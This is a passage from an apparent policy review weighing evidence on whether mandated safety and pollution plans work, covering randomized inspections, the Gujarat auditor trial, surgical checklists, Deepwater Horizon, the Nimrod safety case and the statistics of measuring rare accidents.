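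The gains came from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. Like Kagan's study of paper mills, this suggests that a management system may do little for a firm whose managers cannot or will not use it. But Boudreau did not assign good management at random, and the better-run factories also differed in other ways.

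The law covered both groups of factories, and all but one already had a committee, at least on paper. The experiment therefore measures the effect of strictly enforcing a law that firms had largely neglected, but it can't show how the factories would have fared without the law. *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority’s regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, a Norwegian trial, has the same limitation because it randomly assigned inspections and workshops among home-care services that were all subject to Norway's internal control rule.

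### Random inspections in California and nationwide

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Because the selection was random, regression to the mean should have affected both groups equally.

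Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and their cost fell by 26%. Both estimates are uncertain, with ranges of roughly 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress about the study, reported signs that the effect lasted at least five years. The study used workers' compensation claims because better record-keeping distorts injury logs. Inspected firms were no more likely to close.

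The sample contained only single-site firms with at least ten employees. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2019) studied federal inspections on a larger scale and estimated that each one cut serious injuries by about 9% over five years. Their preplanned analysis gave a smaller figure. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the research, describes a lottery among 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. Injuries that kept people off work fell by 3% at the workplaces chosen for inspection, over the year of the inspection and the next three, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

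Comparing workplaces by lottery result understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about 20% of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of the others within three years. A simple correction for both gives a reduction of about 5%, but this estimate is rough because many of the visits to the other workplaces came late. The injury figures also came from OSHA, so better record-keeping after inspections may have hidden part of the benefit. An effect of 3% to 5% is within the California study's margin of error, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Each federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented about 0.8 serious injuries, so even the smaller effect may be worth paying for.

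Neither study shows whether safety plans contributed to the benefit. California inspectors also enforce fixed standards on the same visit, and RAND found that they seldom cite employers for failing to carry out their safety programs. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from something other than the plans.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Some planning laws leave the checking to private auditors whom the regulated firm hires. Gujarat has used such a system for heavily polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its pollution, recommends improvements and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform of this system over two years at 473 plants, about half of them chosen at random. The reform had four parts:

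- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, without warning;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more.

The researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system, where auditors didn't expect anyone to check their readings. The auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot from their boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many auditors had apparently invented readings a little below the limit. The table gives the share of readings for this pollutant that were between 75% and 100% of the limit.

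| Plants | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements. Gujarat already had rules to prevent this. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for cheating. These rules achieved little while plants still chose and paid their auditors.

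Across all pollutants, the reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed system. The reform therefore changed how individual auditors behaved, rather than just attracting more honest ones.

Pollution at the plants under the reform fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 after limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. Honest audits seem to have reduced pollution where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times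 the limit, but in under 10% of its responses to readings only slightly above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but every auditor in the reformed system became eligible at the same time. The researchers doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the checks, since auditors could have taken the money and continued to invent figures. The effect might fade after two years if auditors began to collude with the engineers.

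It would be harder to apply the same reform to safety plans, because two competent engineers may honestly disagree about whether a hazard analysis is good enough, whereas a second team can check whether an auditor lied about a chimney's smoke by measuring it again. Gujarat's auditors also had to recommend ways to reduce pollution, but the trial did not test whether their advice was good. The trial does give strong reason to distrust audits that the audited firm pays for, including the safety audits that shipowners buy.

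### Advice for polluters in Ohio

One argument for planning laws is that firms miss improvements because they lack information. If so, technical help should reduce pollution even without the threat of a fine. *The effect of compliance assistance on pollution discharges and violations* (2026), in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*, tests this with a program that helped hundreds of water polluters in Ohio. State and federal environmental agencies at first considered the program a success.

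The study found no effect on pollution or on compliance with the rules, and its estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a small effect. Ohio did not choose the polluters at random, so the researchers relied on quirks in how the program spread, which they considered unrelated to the polluters' behaviour. They registered their analysis in advance so that they could not pick the most striking result afterwards. The design is weaker than a randomised trial but much stronger than a before-and-after comparison.

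The result casts some doubt on Bui and Kapon's estimate that state technical assistance cut some toxic releases by about 20%. It casts less doubt on the Massachusetts planning law, which makes a plant study its own costs. A plant that ignores an adviser's suggestions about its discharge permit might still act when it learns how much solvent it wastes.

A compulsory program in the same state seems to have done better. At the end of 2007, after considerable training, Ohio began requiring polluters to report their wastewater discharges through an online system that checks the reports automatically. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* uses a difference-in-differences comparison and finds that reports became more complete and discharges fell. This was not an experiment either, and the training may have helped, but the system also made it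 easier for the regulator to spot violations.

### Surgical checklists by choice and by order

In 2009 researchers working with the World Health Organization (WHO) published results for a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through together. At eight hospitals around the world, deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36% after the hospitals adopted it, according to *Surgical checklists*. The United Kingdom and Canada then made such checklists compulsory. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues reported no significant fall in deaths in Ontario, Canada. Their study covered 109,341 patients before hospitals adopted the checklist and 106,360 after, the largest sample among the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*.

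A surgical checklist differs from a plan in that every hospital gets much the same list and doesn't have to analyse its own risks. But like a plan, it can be filled in without being followed, and this is the most common explanation for the Ontario result. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, an observational study of American hospitals, found that teams often did not use their checklists properly and that some surgical specialties did worse than others. Ontario's result therefore doesn't prove that a checklist is useless to a team that takes it seriously. But a government that makes checklists compulsory has to expect some teams to merely tick the boxes, so the effect of compulsion includes what those teams do.

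The study compared only a few months before and after adoption, and some defenders of checklists argue that teams may need longer to learn a new routine. They may be right, but other improvements in surgery would also reduce deaths over a longer period, and a simple before-and-after comparison could not separate their effects from the checklist's.

Others point out that few surgical patients in Ontario were dying before the checklist, which left little room for improvement. But the study was large enough that it could hardly have missed an effect as large as the one in 2009. Even if only 0.5% of patients had died before the checklist, about 530 of the later patients would have died at the same rate. A 47% reduction would have saved 250 of them, and chance would rarely change the number of deaths by more than about 65. The study could easily have missed a 10% reduction, which would still be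 worthwhile for a checklist that costs so little.

The early results may also overstate the checklist's benefits. If half of all surgical complications are avoidable, a 36% reduction would mean the checklist prevented nearly three-quarters of the avoidable ones. The 2009 study had no comparison group, and hospitals that volunteer to test a checklist are probably keener on it than those required to adopt it. None of the 13 studies in the review was randomised. A separate review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, includes an American study in which wound infections fell significantly in only one of seven types of surgery and deaths did not fall.

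### What a trial of a whole law would need

The experiments make a good case for adding random inspections and independent auditors to an existing law, but they don't show that a planning law with both would work well, because the effect of each part depends on the others. Honest audits in Gujarat probably worked because the regulator punished the worst polluters, and enforcement in Bangladesh helped only factories with decent managers. An inspector could also enforce a bad plan perfectly without making anyone safer. The checklist studies are a reason not to assume that volunteers' results will carry over to everyone else.

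Another limitation is that the Californian workplaces that were not inspected still had to have a safety program, and some employers may have improved theirs in case an inspector came. That benefit would appear in both groups, so comparing them would not measure it. As Levine told Congress, the study does not measure the effect of the threat of inspection, or of rules that employers follow anyway. Those effects could be the largest that a planning law has, or close to zero.

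Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2023), in *Randomized Regulation*, show that a whole law can be tested by experiment. They worked with Kenya's government to test new patient safety rules at all 1,348 health facilities in three counties. They divided the facilities into 273 local markets and randomly chose the markets where inspectors would enforce the rules, with powers to issue warnings and close facilities. Compliance with the safety checklist rose by 0.49 standard deviations in the chosen markets. The experiment did not test planning, because the rules set fixed standards, and the researchers had no data on patient deaths or infections.

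Bedoya and colleagues assigned whole markets rather than single clinics because closing one clinic sends its patients to another nearby. If factories copy ideas from competitors, a trial of a planning law might likewise have to assign whole industries or regions. A government that was going to phase in the law anyway could draw lots to decide which industries or regions had to start first.

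## Fieldwork and document reviews of plans that stayed on paper

Injury and pollution figures can show that a planning law achieved little, but they seldom explain why. To find out, researchers read the plans, interview the staff who have to follow them and watch the work. At two Australian mining companies, safety systems worked at some mines and became form-filling at others. The difference seems to have depended largely on how much workers trusted their managers. Official reviews of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the loss of a British military aircraft describe officially approved plans that were badly wrong about the danger. These cases help explain how plans fail, but they are poor evidence of how often plans fail.

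### Scoring a plan

The cheapest method is to score each plan against a checklist of what a good plan should contain, such as data on each hazard, a named person in charge and a deadline for each measure. Two people read every plan separately and give a point for each item they find. Researchers have scored AI developers' safety frameworks in much the same way.

The percentage of items on which two readers agree can make these scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose two careless readers each tick "named person in charge" for 90% of plans, at random. They will both tick it for 81% of plans and both leave it blank for 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time without having read anything. A common correction removes this chance agreement:

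corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If the readers agree on 90% of plans and would agree on 82% by chance, the corrected figure is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In 2014 Mark Stevens, Ward Lyles and Philip Berke urged scholars who score local governments' plans to use a measure that allows for chance.

The main evidence that better plans lead to better results also comes from local governments, which in the United States write plans for floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards. Raymond Burby compared states and found that insured losses from disasters were lower in those that required local governments to plan. Arthur Nelson and Steven French scored the earthquake sections of local plans in the Los Angeles area and found that homes in places with better plans suffered less damage in the 1994 Northridge earthquake.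 Places with good plans may also have had newer houses or stricter building inspectors, which could explain some of the difference.

These results may not carry over to firms. A town's plan can directly control how many houses flood, because the town can refuse permission to build on a flood plain, but a firm's safety plan works only if its staff change what they do. There is little comparable evidence on whether firms with higher-scoring plans have fewer accidents. *Safety Cases*, a paper on the documents in which operators of dangerous equipment argue that it is safe, says the question of how far those documents achieve their purpose still needs better answers.

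A researcher doing fieldwork can ask a mechanic to describe a job, compare the answer with the written procedure, and then watch the job. This is how Bhattacharya learned that ships' officers filled in forms long after the task. But fieldwork is slow, so the samples are small. People may also take more care while someone is watching, and a worker with a grudge may exaggerate in interviews.

### The same safety system at different mines

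Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied 13 mines owned by two companies, which they call Minerals Inc and Coal Company. They interviewed 151 managers and workers at the mines and 12 people at the head offices.

Minerals Inc required all its mines to run a safety management system that met the same company standards, and audited them. Gunningham and Sinclair ranked five of the mines by combining injury figures and audit scores over five years, counting the latest year five times as much as the earliest. On this measure, the worst mine did twice as badly as the best.

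Workers at the three low-ranked mines deeply distrusted their managers, unlike those at the two high-ranked mines. Some of the mistrust went back to decades of strikes and fatal accidents across the industry, and some to events at a single mine. At one Coal Company mine, workers set out to isolate the managers they blamed for an abandoned attempt to cut jobs. Mistrust damages a safety system because the system relies on workers' reports. A miner who expects to be punished for a near miss keeps quiet about it, so managers don't learn about the hazard.

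Underground crews rarely see a senior manager, so the system also relied on deputies, the lowest rank of manager, who work alongside the crew. Most mines had promoted their deputies from the crews, and many deputies were unsure whether they belonged with management or the crew. Supervisors had reprimanded several for putting safety ahead of production, so deputies were least likely to get into trouble if they did the minimum.

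Middle managers, such as engineers and shift supervisors, often saw the system as extra paperwork, and some saw it as a way for their superiors to watch them. They let overdue safety tasks pile up. At one mine, workers had to fill in a card analysing the risks before each new job. They readily admitted that they commonly took a week's worth of cards home and filled them in ahead of time. Many workers at Coal Company said managers gave them no time to fill in the cards and objected if they took time to do it.

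At the best mines, managers answered complaints promptly, even if only to explain why they would do nothing. One manager shut down the whole mine, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem. Workers usually resented programs in which colleagues or supervisors observed how safely they worked, but one mine introduced such a program successfully by involving a respected group of miners from the start.

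The link between trust and safety is plausible, but the study can't show which caused which. Frequent accidents give miners good reason to distrust managers. The ranking also includes audit scores, which partly measure how well a mine ran the system rather than how safe it was. With only five mines, the two with the most trust would take the top two places by chance one time in ten, even if trust had no connection with the ranking. On the other hand, distrustful miners probably report fewer injuries, so the worst mines may have been even more dangerous than they looked.

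Most of this evidence concerns a company's rules for its own mines, but the problem is much the same when a government imposes the system. Coal Company introduced company-wide standards partly because new regulations required safety management systems and the authorities had begun to prosecute individual managers. Its mine managers doubted head office, and one senior executive admitted losing interest when reading charts of the system.

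Gunningham and Sinclair argue that stricter auditing can backfire, because people who feel watched do more empty form-filling. The Gujarat trial suggests otherwise, perhaps because a pollution reading is easier to check than whether a miner thought about the job before filling in a card. Minerals Inc's recorded incidents fell steadily after it introduced its safety system, which may have helped, but there is no comparison group to show what caused the fall.

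### Oil spill plans in the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers. The BP well beneath it leaked an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil before engineers stopped the flow in July. US law required BP to have a plan for the worst spill it could foresee. The US Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011) found that the plan complied with federal rules.

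BP's plan assumed that a blowout would release 250,000 barrels a day, and listed skimming equipment that could collect 492,000 barrels a day. The leak began at about 62,000 barrels a day, about an eighth of the listed capacity. But the response skimmed only about 3% of the oil, an average of about 1,700 barrels a day over the 86 days of the leak.

Much of the fault lay with the rules. The capacity figure came from a planning standard that the Coast Guard review calls highly inaccurate. A five-mile safety zone around the well also kept many skimmers away. The regulations did not require a plan for capturing oil at the seabed, which turned out to be the most successful method. Devices at the well recovered about 17% of the oil, but engineers had to design and build them after the leak began. The campaign group PEER complained in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* that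 the plan did not cover how to handle a deep-water blowout. That is a fair criticism of BP, but the government had not asked for the plan to cover one.

BP had hired the contractors its plan listed, and they turned up, so the plan differed from a safety form that nobody follows. As at San Bruno, the company acted on a plan that was wrong about something important.

A Houston consulting firm wrote the document. Representative Edward Markey said at a congressional hearing that five oil companies' plans were 90% identical, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *House panel cites similarities in majors' spill plans*. The Press Herald reported that each plan was more than 500 pages long, that four discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, and that three listed a phone number for a scientist who had died in 2005.

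The shared text is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies drilled in the same sea and relied on the same contractor for equipment. Mentioning walruses also didn't make the spill worse, but the mistakes suggest that few people had read the plans carefully. The offshore regulator had checked that BP's plan was complete and looked more closely at its main parts, including the worst case, even though BP had left out the data behind its 250,000-barrel estimate. The Coast Guard, which directs the response to a spill at sea, could have commented on the plan but did not. Many of its staff with prominent roles in the response had never seen the plan.

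### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

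The Nimrod had a safety case, which took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes failures by all three organisations involved:

- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, and didn't tell its customer how many remained.
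- The ministry's Nimrod team did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later classed the fatal hazard as "tolerable".
- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of the reports.

Those involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. It is convincing that the risk would have been found, since engineers only had to notice that fuel pipes ran close to very hot ones. But the claim about preventing the accident also assumes that the ministry would have paid for a repair when it was trying to cut costs by 20%.

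### Why plans stay on paper

Weak penalties may explain some of these failures, as with California's small fines for neglecting safety programs, but not all of them. An oil company has a strong incentive to avoid an enormous spill, and Minerals Inc had set itself stricter standards than the law did. At the mines, what mattered was individuals' incentives, such as those of a miner whose supervisor wanted more coal. Tougher enforcement does not always change those incentives. In New South Wales, inspectors switched from friendly advice to deterrence after a mining disaster. Gunningham and Sinclair's *Regulation and the role of trust* found that the friendly approach could leave inspectors too close to the companies, but that deterrence could be just as counterproductive.

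Plans may also stay on paper because firms write them for outsiders. A company that needs a permit or a signature wants a document that makes its operations look safe, which discourages the author from looking for hazards. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that people wrote safety cases to argue that equipment was safe instead of to find out what could make it dangerous. Some miners likewise thought written procedures existed to protect managers.

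Haddon-Cave also blames consultants, who may never have seen the equipment and who pad their reports to justify their invoices. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base had heard of its safety case. A railway inspector had made a similar complaint to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London, saying that safety cases written by outside consultants were completely ineffective. But plans written in-house can fail too. The ministry's own staff classed the Nimrod's fire risk as tolerable. Minerals Inc designed its own system, but miners underground may consider head office as much an outsider as a consultant.

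A shortage of inspectors is probably the weakest of these explanations on its own. The offshore regulator reviewed BP's plan, and the Ministry of Defence had an adviser whose job was to check the safety case. A former railway inspector told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good. Hiring more inspectors to do the same would not have helped, because they would need the time and skill to compare the plan with the work.

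These explanations overlap, and we can't tell from the cases how much each one matters. But they all fit a pattern in which the people who knew most about the danger had little part in writing the plan. Haddon-Cave recommended that maintenance and operating staff play a major role in future, and Gunningham and Sinclair found that miners were more likely to adopt safety measures they had helped to design.

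### Whether a poor plan is better than none

Defenders of planning laws reply that even a poor plan is useful because it puts the firm's promises in writing. An inspector can compare the promises with the work, a court can ask why managers ignored them, and a worker can point to them when refusing a dangerous job. Haddon-Cave criticized safety cases but wanted the ministry to keep them in a shorter form and rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

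Injuries appeared to fall after California inspectors cited firms for neglecting their safety programs, which gives this argument some support. The Nimrod's records listed the fatal hazard as unresolved, so anyone who had read them closely could have asked about it before the aircraft took off. After the crash, which killed 14 people, the records also helped the Review establish who had approved what.

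But a firm can be held only to what its plan says. BP's plan met the rules, so an inspector would have had little to object to. Making plans easier to enforce may also encourage firms to write vaguer ones. A bad plan can also do harm, because people stop looking for a danger they believe someone has dealt with. Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases had become dangerous for this reason. There seems to be no study of how often inspectors, courts or workers have made good use of a poor plan, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

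### How common paper compliance is

Inquiries after disasters can't answer this question, because they examine only the plans that came before a disaster. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms have plans that exist only on paper, and 5% of them have a serious accident, compared with 0.5% of the other 900. The first group would have about five accidents and the second four or five. Investigators would find paper plans at roughly half of the firms that had accidents, although only a tenth of all firms had such plans.

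Investigators also know what went wrong, which makes the gap in a plan easier to see. Almost any 500-page document contains mistakes, and nobody holds a hearing about the mistakes in a plan that worked. The Coast Guard review credits the same national system with dealing effectively with about 1,500 oil spills a year since 1990. Most were far smaller than the Deepwater Horizon spill, so they show that the system could handle ordinary accidents but not whether the plans for extreme ones were adequate.

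Gunningham and Sinclair avoided part of this problem by including mines with good safety records as well as bad ones. But they and the companies chose the mines to get a wide range, so the share with empty systems can't be applied to the whole industry. For a reliable estimate, researchers would need to compare plans with the work on site at a random sample of firms.

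## Why effects on rare accidents are hard to measure

Studying a random sample of firms could show how many follow their plans, but not whether the plans prevent disasters, because most firms would never have had a disaster even without a plan. If an industry has four serious accidents a year and a planning mandate cuts them by 30%, researchers need about 37 years of data from before the law and 37 from after to have a good chance of detecting the effect. They can get an answer much sooner by measuring near misses or other proxies for accidents, but these proxies mislead when the worst accidents have different causes.

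### How many accidents a study needs

Accident counts vary by chance even when the danger stays the same. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. An industry that averages four accidents a year will then have between two and six in about 80% of years.

Suppose researchers compare two periods of equal length, one before a law and one after it. Let e be the expected number of accidents in the first period, and let R be the accident rate after the law divided by the rate before it, so R is 0.7 for a 30% fall. The expected drop in accidents is (1 − R) × e. The standard error of the observed drop is √((1 + R) × e), because chance affects both counts.

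Researchers need a drop of at least 1.96 standard errors for significance at the usual 5% level. They also want a good chance of detecting a real effect, known as the study's power. For 80% power the expected drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for e gives:

e = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + R) / (1 − R)²

For a 30% fall, this is 7.84 × 1.7 / 0.09, or about 148 accidents. The table's middle column comes from *Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates*, which reproduces figures from a 1991 handbook on field trials edited by Smith and Morrow.

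| True fall in accidents | Expected accidents needed before the law | Years needed on each side of the law, at four accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 372 |
| 20% | 353 | 88 |
| 30% | 148 | 37 |
| 50% | 47 | 12 |
| 80% | 15 | 4 |

Small effects are the most plausible and the hardest to detect. Random inspections in California cut injuries by about 9%. If a planning mandate reduced a type of accident that happens four times a year by the same percentage, it would take centuries to confirm the reduction.

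A shorter study will probably miss a real effect, and will exaggerate any effect it does find. Suppose a law cuts accidents by 30%, and a study covers the ten years before it and the ten years after, with 40 accidents expected before and 28 after. The study would have about a three in ten chance of a statistically significant result. If there were exactly 40 accidents before the law, the result would be significant only with 24 or fewer afterwards, which is a fall of at least 40% when the true effect is 30%. Selective publication makes the exaggeration worse. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, quotes a warning that academics may choose to study regulations that are likely to give them a publishable finding.

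If a long record from before the law established the old accident rate almost exactly, researchers would need roughly half as many years of data afterwards. But most complications increase the amount of data needed. Booms and recessions make accident counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, and if the variance is twice the average, a study needs twice as many accidents. A comparison group of the same size roughly doubles the requirement again because it adds its own chance variation.

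### When no accident has happened

Some disasters are so rare that none are recorded after a law takes effect. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a simple formula for this situation, the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n.

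The rule follows from the chance of seeing no explosions. If each plant has a probability p of exploding in a year, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ over n plant-years. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a higher risk would probably have produced at least one explosion.

If 100 chemical plants operate under a new law for five years without an explosion, the risk could still be as high as 0.6% per plant per year, enough to cause an average of three explosions over those five years. To show that the risk is below one in 10,000 per plant per year, the same plants would have to go 300 years without an explosion.

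Even a drop from five accidents to none, over periods of equal length, is not quite statistically significant. If the law had no effect, each accident would be equally likely to happen in either period, and there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that all five happened in the same period. With six accidents, the chance would be 1 in 32, which is below the usual 5% threshold.

The rule of three is also a bad way to compare laws. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using it to compare interventions can lead to incoherent assessments. If one country's law covers 50 firms and another's covers 500, and neither country has an accident in the first year, the limits are 6% and 0.6%. The second law looks ten times better only because it covers more firms.

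Regulators and others can misjudge safety rules by taking years without a disaster as proof that the rules work, or a single disaster as proof that they have failed, according to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by experts who advise the US government. Many observers thought American offshore drilling rules were working well until the Deepwater Horizon explosion in April 2010. Weeks earlier, President Obama had said that technology had made drilling significantly safer.

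Suppose weak rules lead to one blowout every 20 years on average and strong rules to one every 40. The chance of 20 years without a blowout is then 37% under the weak rules and 61% under the strong ones. Such a period is only about 1.6 times as likely under the strong rules, so it is very weak evidence. A blowout in any given year is also weak evidence, because it is only about twice as likely under the weak rules.

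### Laws passed just after disasters

Governments often tighten safety rules after an unusually high number of accidents. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013) describes demands for new rules after the financial crisis, Deepwater Horizon and a West Virginia mine explosion that killed 29 people. Because accident numbers tend to fall back toward their average after a peak (regression to the mean), such laws can look effective even if they do nothing.

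Suppose an industry averages four accidents a year, with no trend, and the legislature passes a law after the first year with eight or more. Such a year comes about once every 20 years. Even if the law has no effect, the next year will have four accidents on average, so the law will appear to have halved accidents.

Averaging over several years reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The earlier years average only about 3.75 accidents, because a year with eight or more would already have triggered the law. A five-year baseline that ends with a year of eight accidents averages 4.6, so a law with no effect appears to cut accidents by 13%. Leaving out the bad year overcorrects, and the same law appears to raise accidents by 7%. A 20-year baseline that includes the bad year is nearly right, but few industries have comparable records going back that far.

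A disaster that leads to a new safety rule can also bring other changes. The US regulator had encouraged offshore operators to run safety management systems since the mid-1990s and in 2006 proposed making them compulsory, but it finalised the rule only in October 2010, about six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The government also created a new offshore safety agency. If drilling became safer after 2010, the rule, the new agency and the companies' own fear of another blowout could all have contributed.

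### Laws that change what firms report

A planning mandate usually makes firms record accidents more carefully, so a successful law can seem to make safety worse. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year and reports half of them. A new law cuts accidents to 70 but raises the share reported to 80%. Reported accidents then rise from 50 to 56. Something like this probably happened in the Bangladeshi garment factories.

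The same problem affects reports of no accidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm before treating "no events" as reassuring. A regulator that has just started collecting accident reports should check the same things about its figures.

Some firms respond to a law by keeping their hazards out of the records. The National Academies cite a 1998 study of risk management plans for hazardous chemicals, which found that some smaller firms moved chemicals off site to stay below the regulatory threshold. Some of those chemicals were then stored unsafely, so the danger increased even though fewer firms had to report.

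Deaths and lost ships are harder to hide, but they are the rarest events. If one accident in 20 kills somebody, a study that counts only fatal accidents needs 20 times as many years of data to record the same number of accidents. Insurance claims are sometimes a good compromise.

### Harm from a few extreme events

A count of accidents gives a small spill the same weight as a catastrophic one. Suppose an offshore industry has 40 small spills a year, averaging 100 barrels each, and a blowout of 4.9 million barrels once every 50 years on average. The small spills release 4,000 barrels a year, and the blowouts release an average of 98,000 barrels a year.

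A law that only made blowouts 10% less likely would keep nearly five times as much oil out of the sea as a law that halved the number of small spills, but no study could detect its effect. Halving the number of small spills would look like a great success, even though it would prevent only 2% of the expected pollution. Measuring barrels spilled instead of counting spills doesn't solve the problem, because about two-thirds of 20-year studies would include no blowout, and in the rest the blowout would release far more oil than all the other spills combined.

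Regulators have often left rare accidents out of their calculations. Risk Management's *Black Swan or Black Sheep?* (2011) found no evidence that the US offshore regulator had estimated the probability of a very large spill from BP's well. The regulator's quantitative methods relied on past data and mostly covered common incidents. For extreme incidents, it asked companies to describe a worst case and how they would respond, but not how likely it was.

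### Too few places to compare

Adding more firms to a study doesn't help much if they are all under the same government. Suppose one country out of eight adopts a planning mandate and then has the largest fall in accidents. Even if the law did nothing, that would happen one time in eight, whether each country has ten plants or 10,000. To reach the usual 5% standard for statistical significance by this method, the country would need to have the largest fall among at least 20 countries.

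International companies make the comparison even harder. Most offshore drilling contractors work in several countries that already require safety management systems. The National Academies point out that it is difficult to tell whether the US rule changed anything at a multinational firm based in Britain, because Britain had required similar systems for years.

Uncovered firms also make a poor comparison group if they compete with covered ones. Morgenstern notes that regulation can indirectly affect firms it doesn't cover. If a safety law raises costs at some plants, customers may switch to uncovered ones, which then run harder and have more accidents. The covered plants would look safer partly because the others had become more dangerous. Comparing covered plants with plants in an unrelated industry avoids this problem, but the two industries may have different accident trends.

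### Near misses and other precursors

A precursor is an event that can lead to an accident but usually doesn't, such as a gas leak that never ignites. If there are 25 precursors for every accident, an industry with four accidents a year has 100 precursors a year. By counting precursors, researchers could detect a 30% fall with data from about 18 months before the law and 18 months after it, instead of 37 years each.

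The accident rate is the rate of precursors multiplied by the probability that each one becomes an accident. Counting precursors is a good substitute for counting accidents only if that probability stays the same. A law that led plants to install better sprinklers might prevent most gas leaks from becoming disasters without preventing any leaks, and researchers who counted only leaks would wrongly conclude that the law had failed.

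The opposite mistake, which is more dangerous, happens when minor and catastrophic accidents have different causes. A refinery can prevent cuts and falls by issuing gloves and marking its walkways, but neither will stop a corroded pressure vessel from bursting. Its injury rate could drop every year until the vessel fails. In filings by US chemical plants, accidents became rarer, but deaths rose because of one explosion.

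Some disasters also happen only when several things fail at once. The National Academies describe the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", in which minor faults combine and defeat the safety devices. Suppose a pump fails on 1% of days and its alarm fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both happen on one day in 10,000. If the same neglected maintenance causes both, they could coincide on one day in 100. The danger would be 100 times greater, even though the pump and the alarm would each fail as often as before.

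Norway has made one of the most ambitious attempts to use precursors. Its offshore safety regulator combines reports of events such as gas leaks, fires and losses of well control into a weighted index of major accident risk. The index suggests that the risk fell by about 50% over roughly a decade. These precursors are more useful than minor injuries because they are more closely related to major accidents. But major accidents are too rare to check whether the index is accurate. Even if it is, nobody knows how much of the fall came from Norway's planning rules.

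Workers can also easily leave near misses unreported, as on the tankers where crews feared for their contracts. The US offshore regulator set up a voluntary, confidential system to encourage reports. This should increase reporting, but a rising count could then mean either more danger or more trust in the system.

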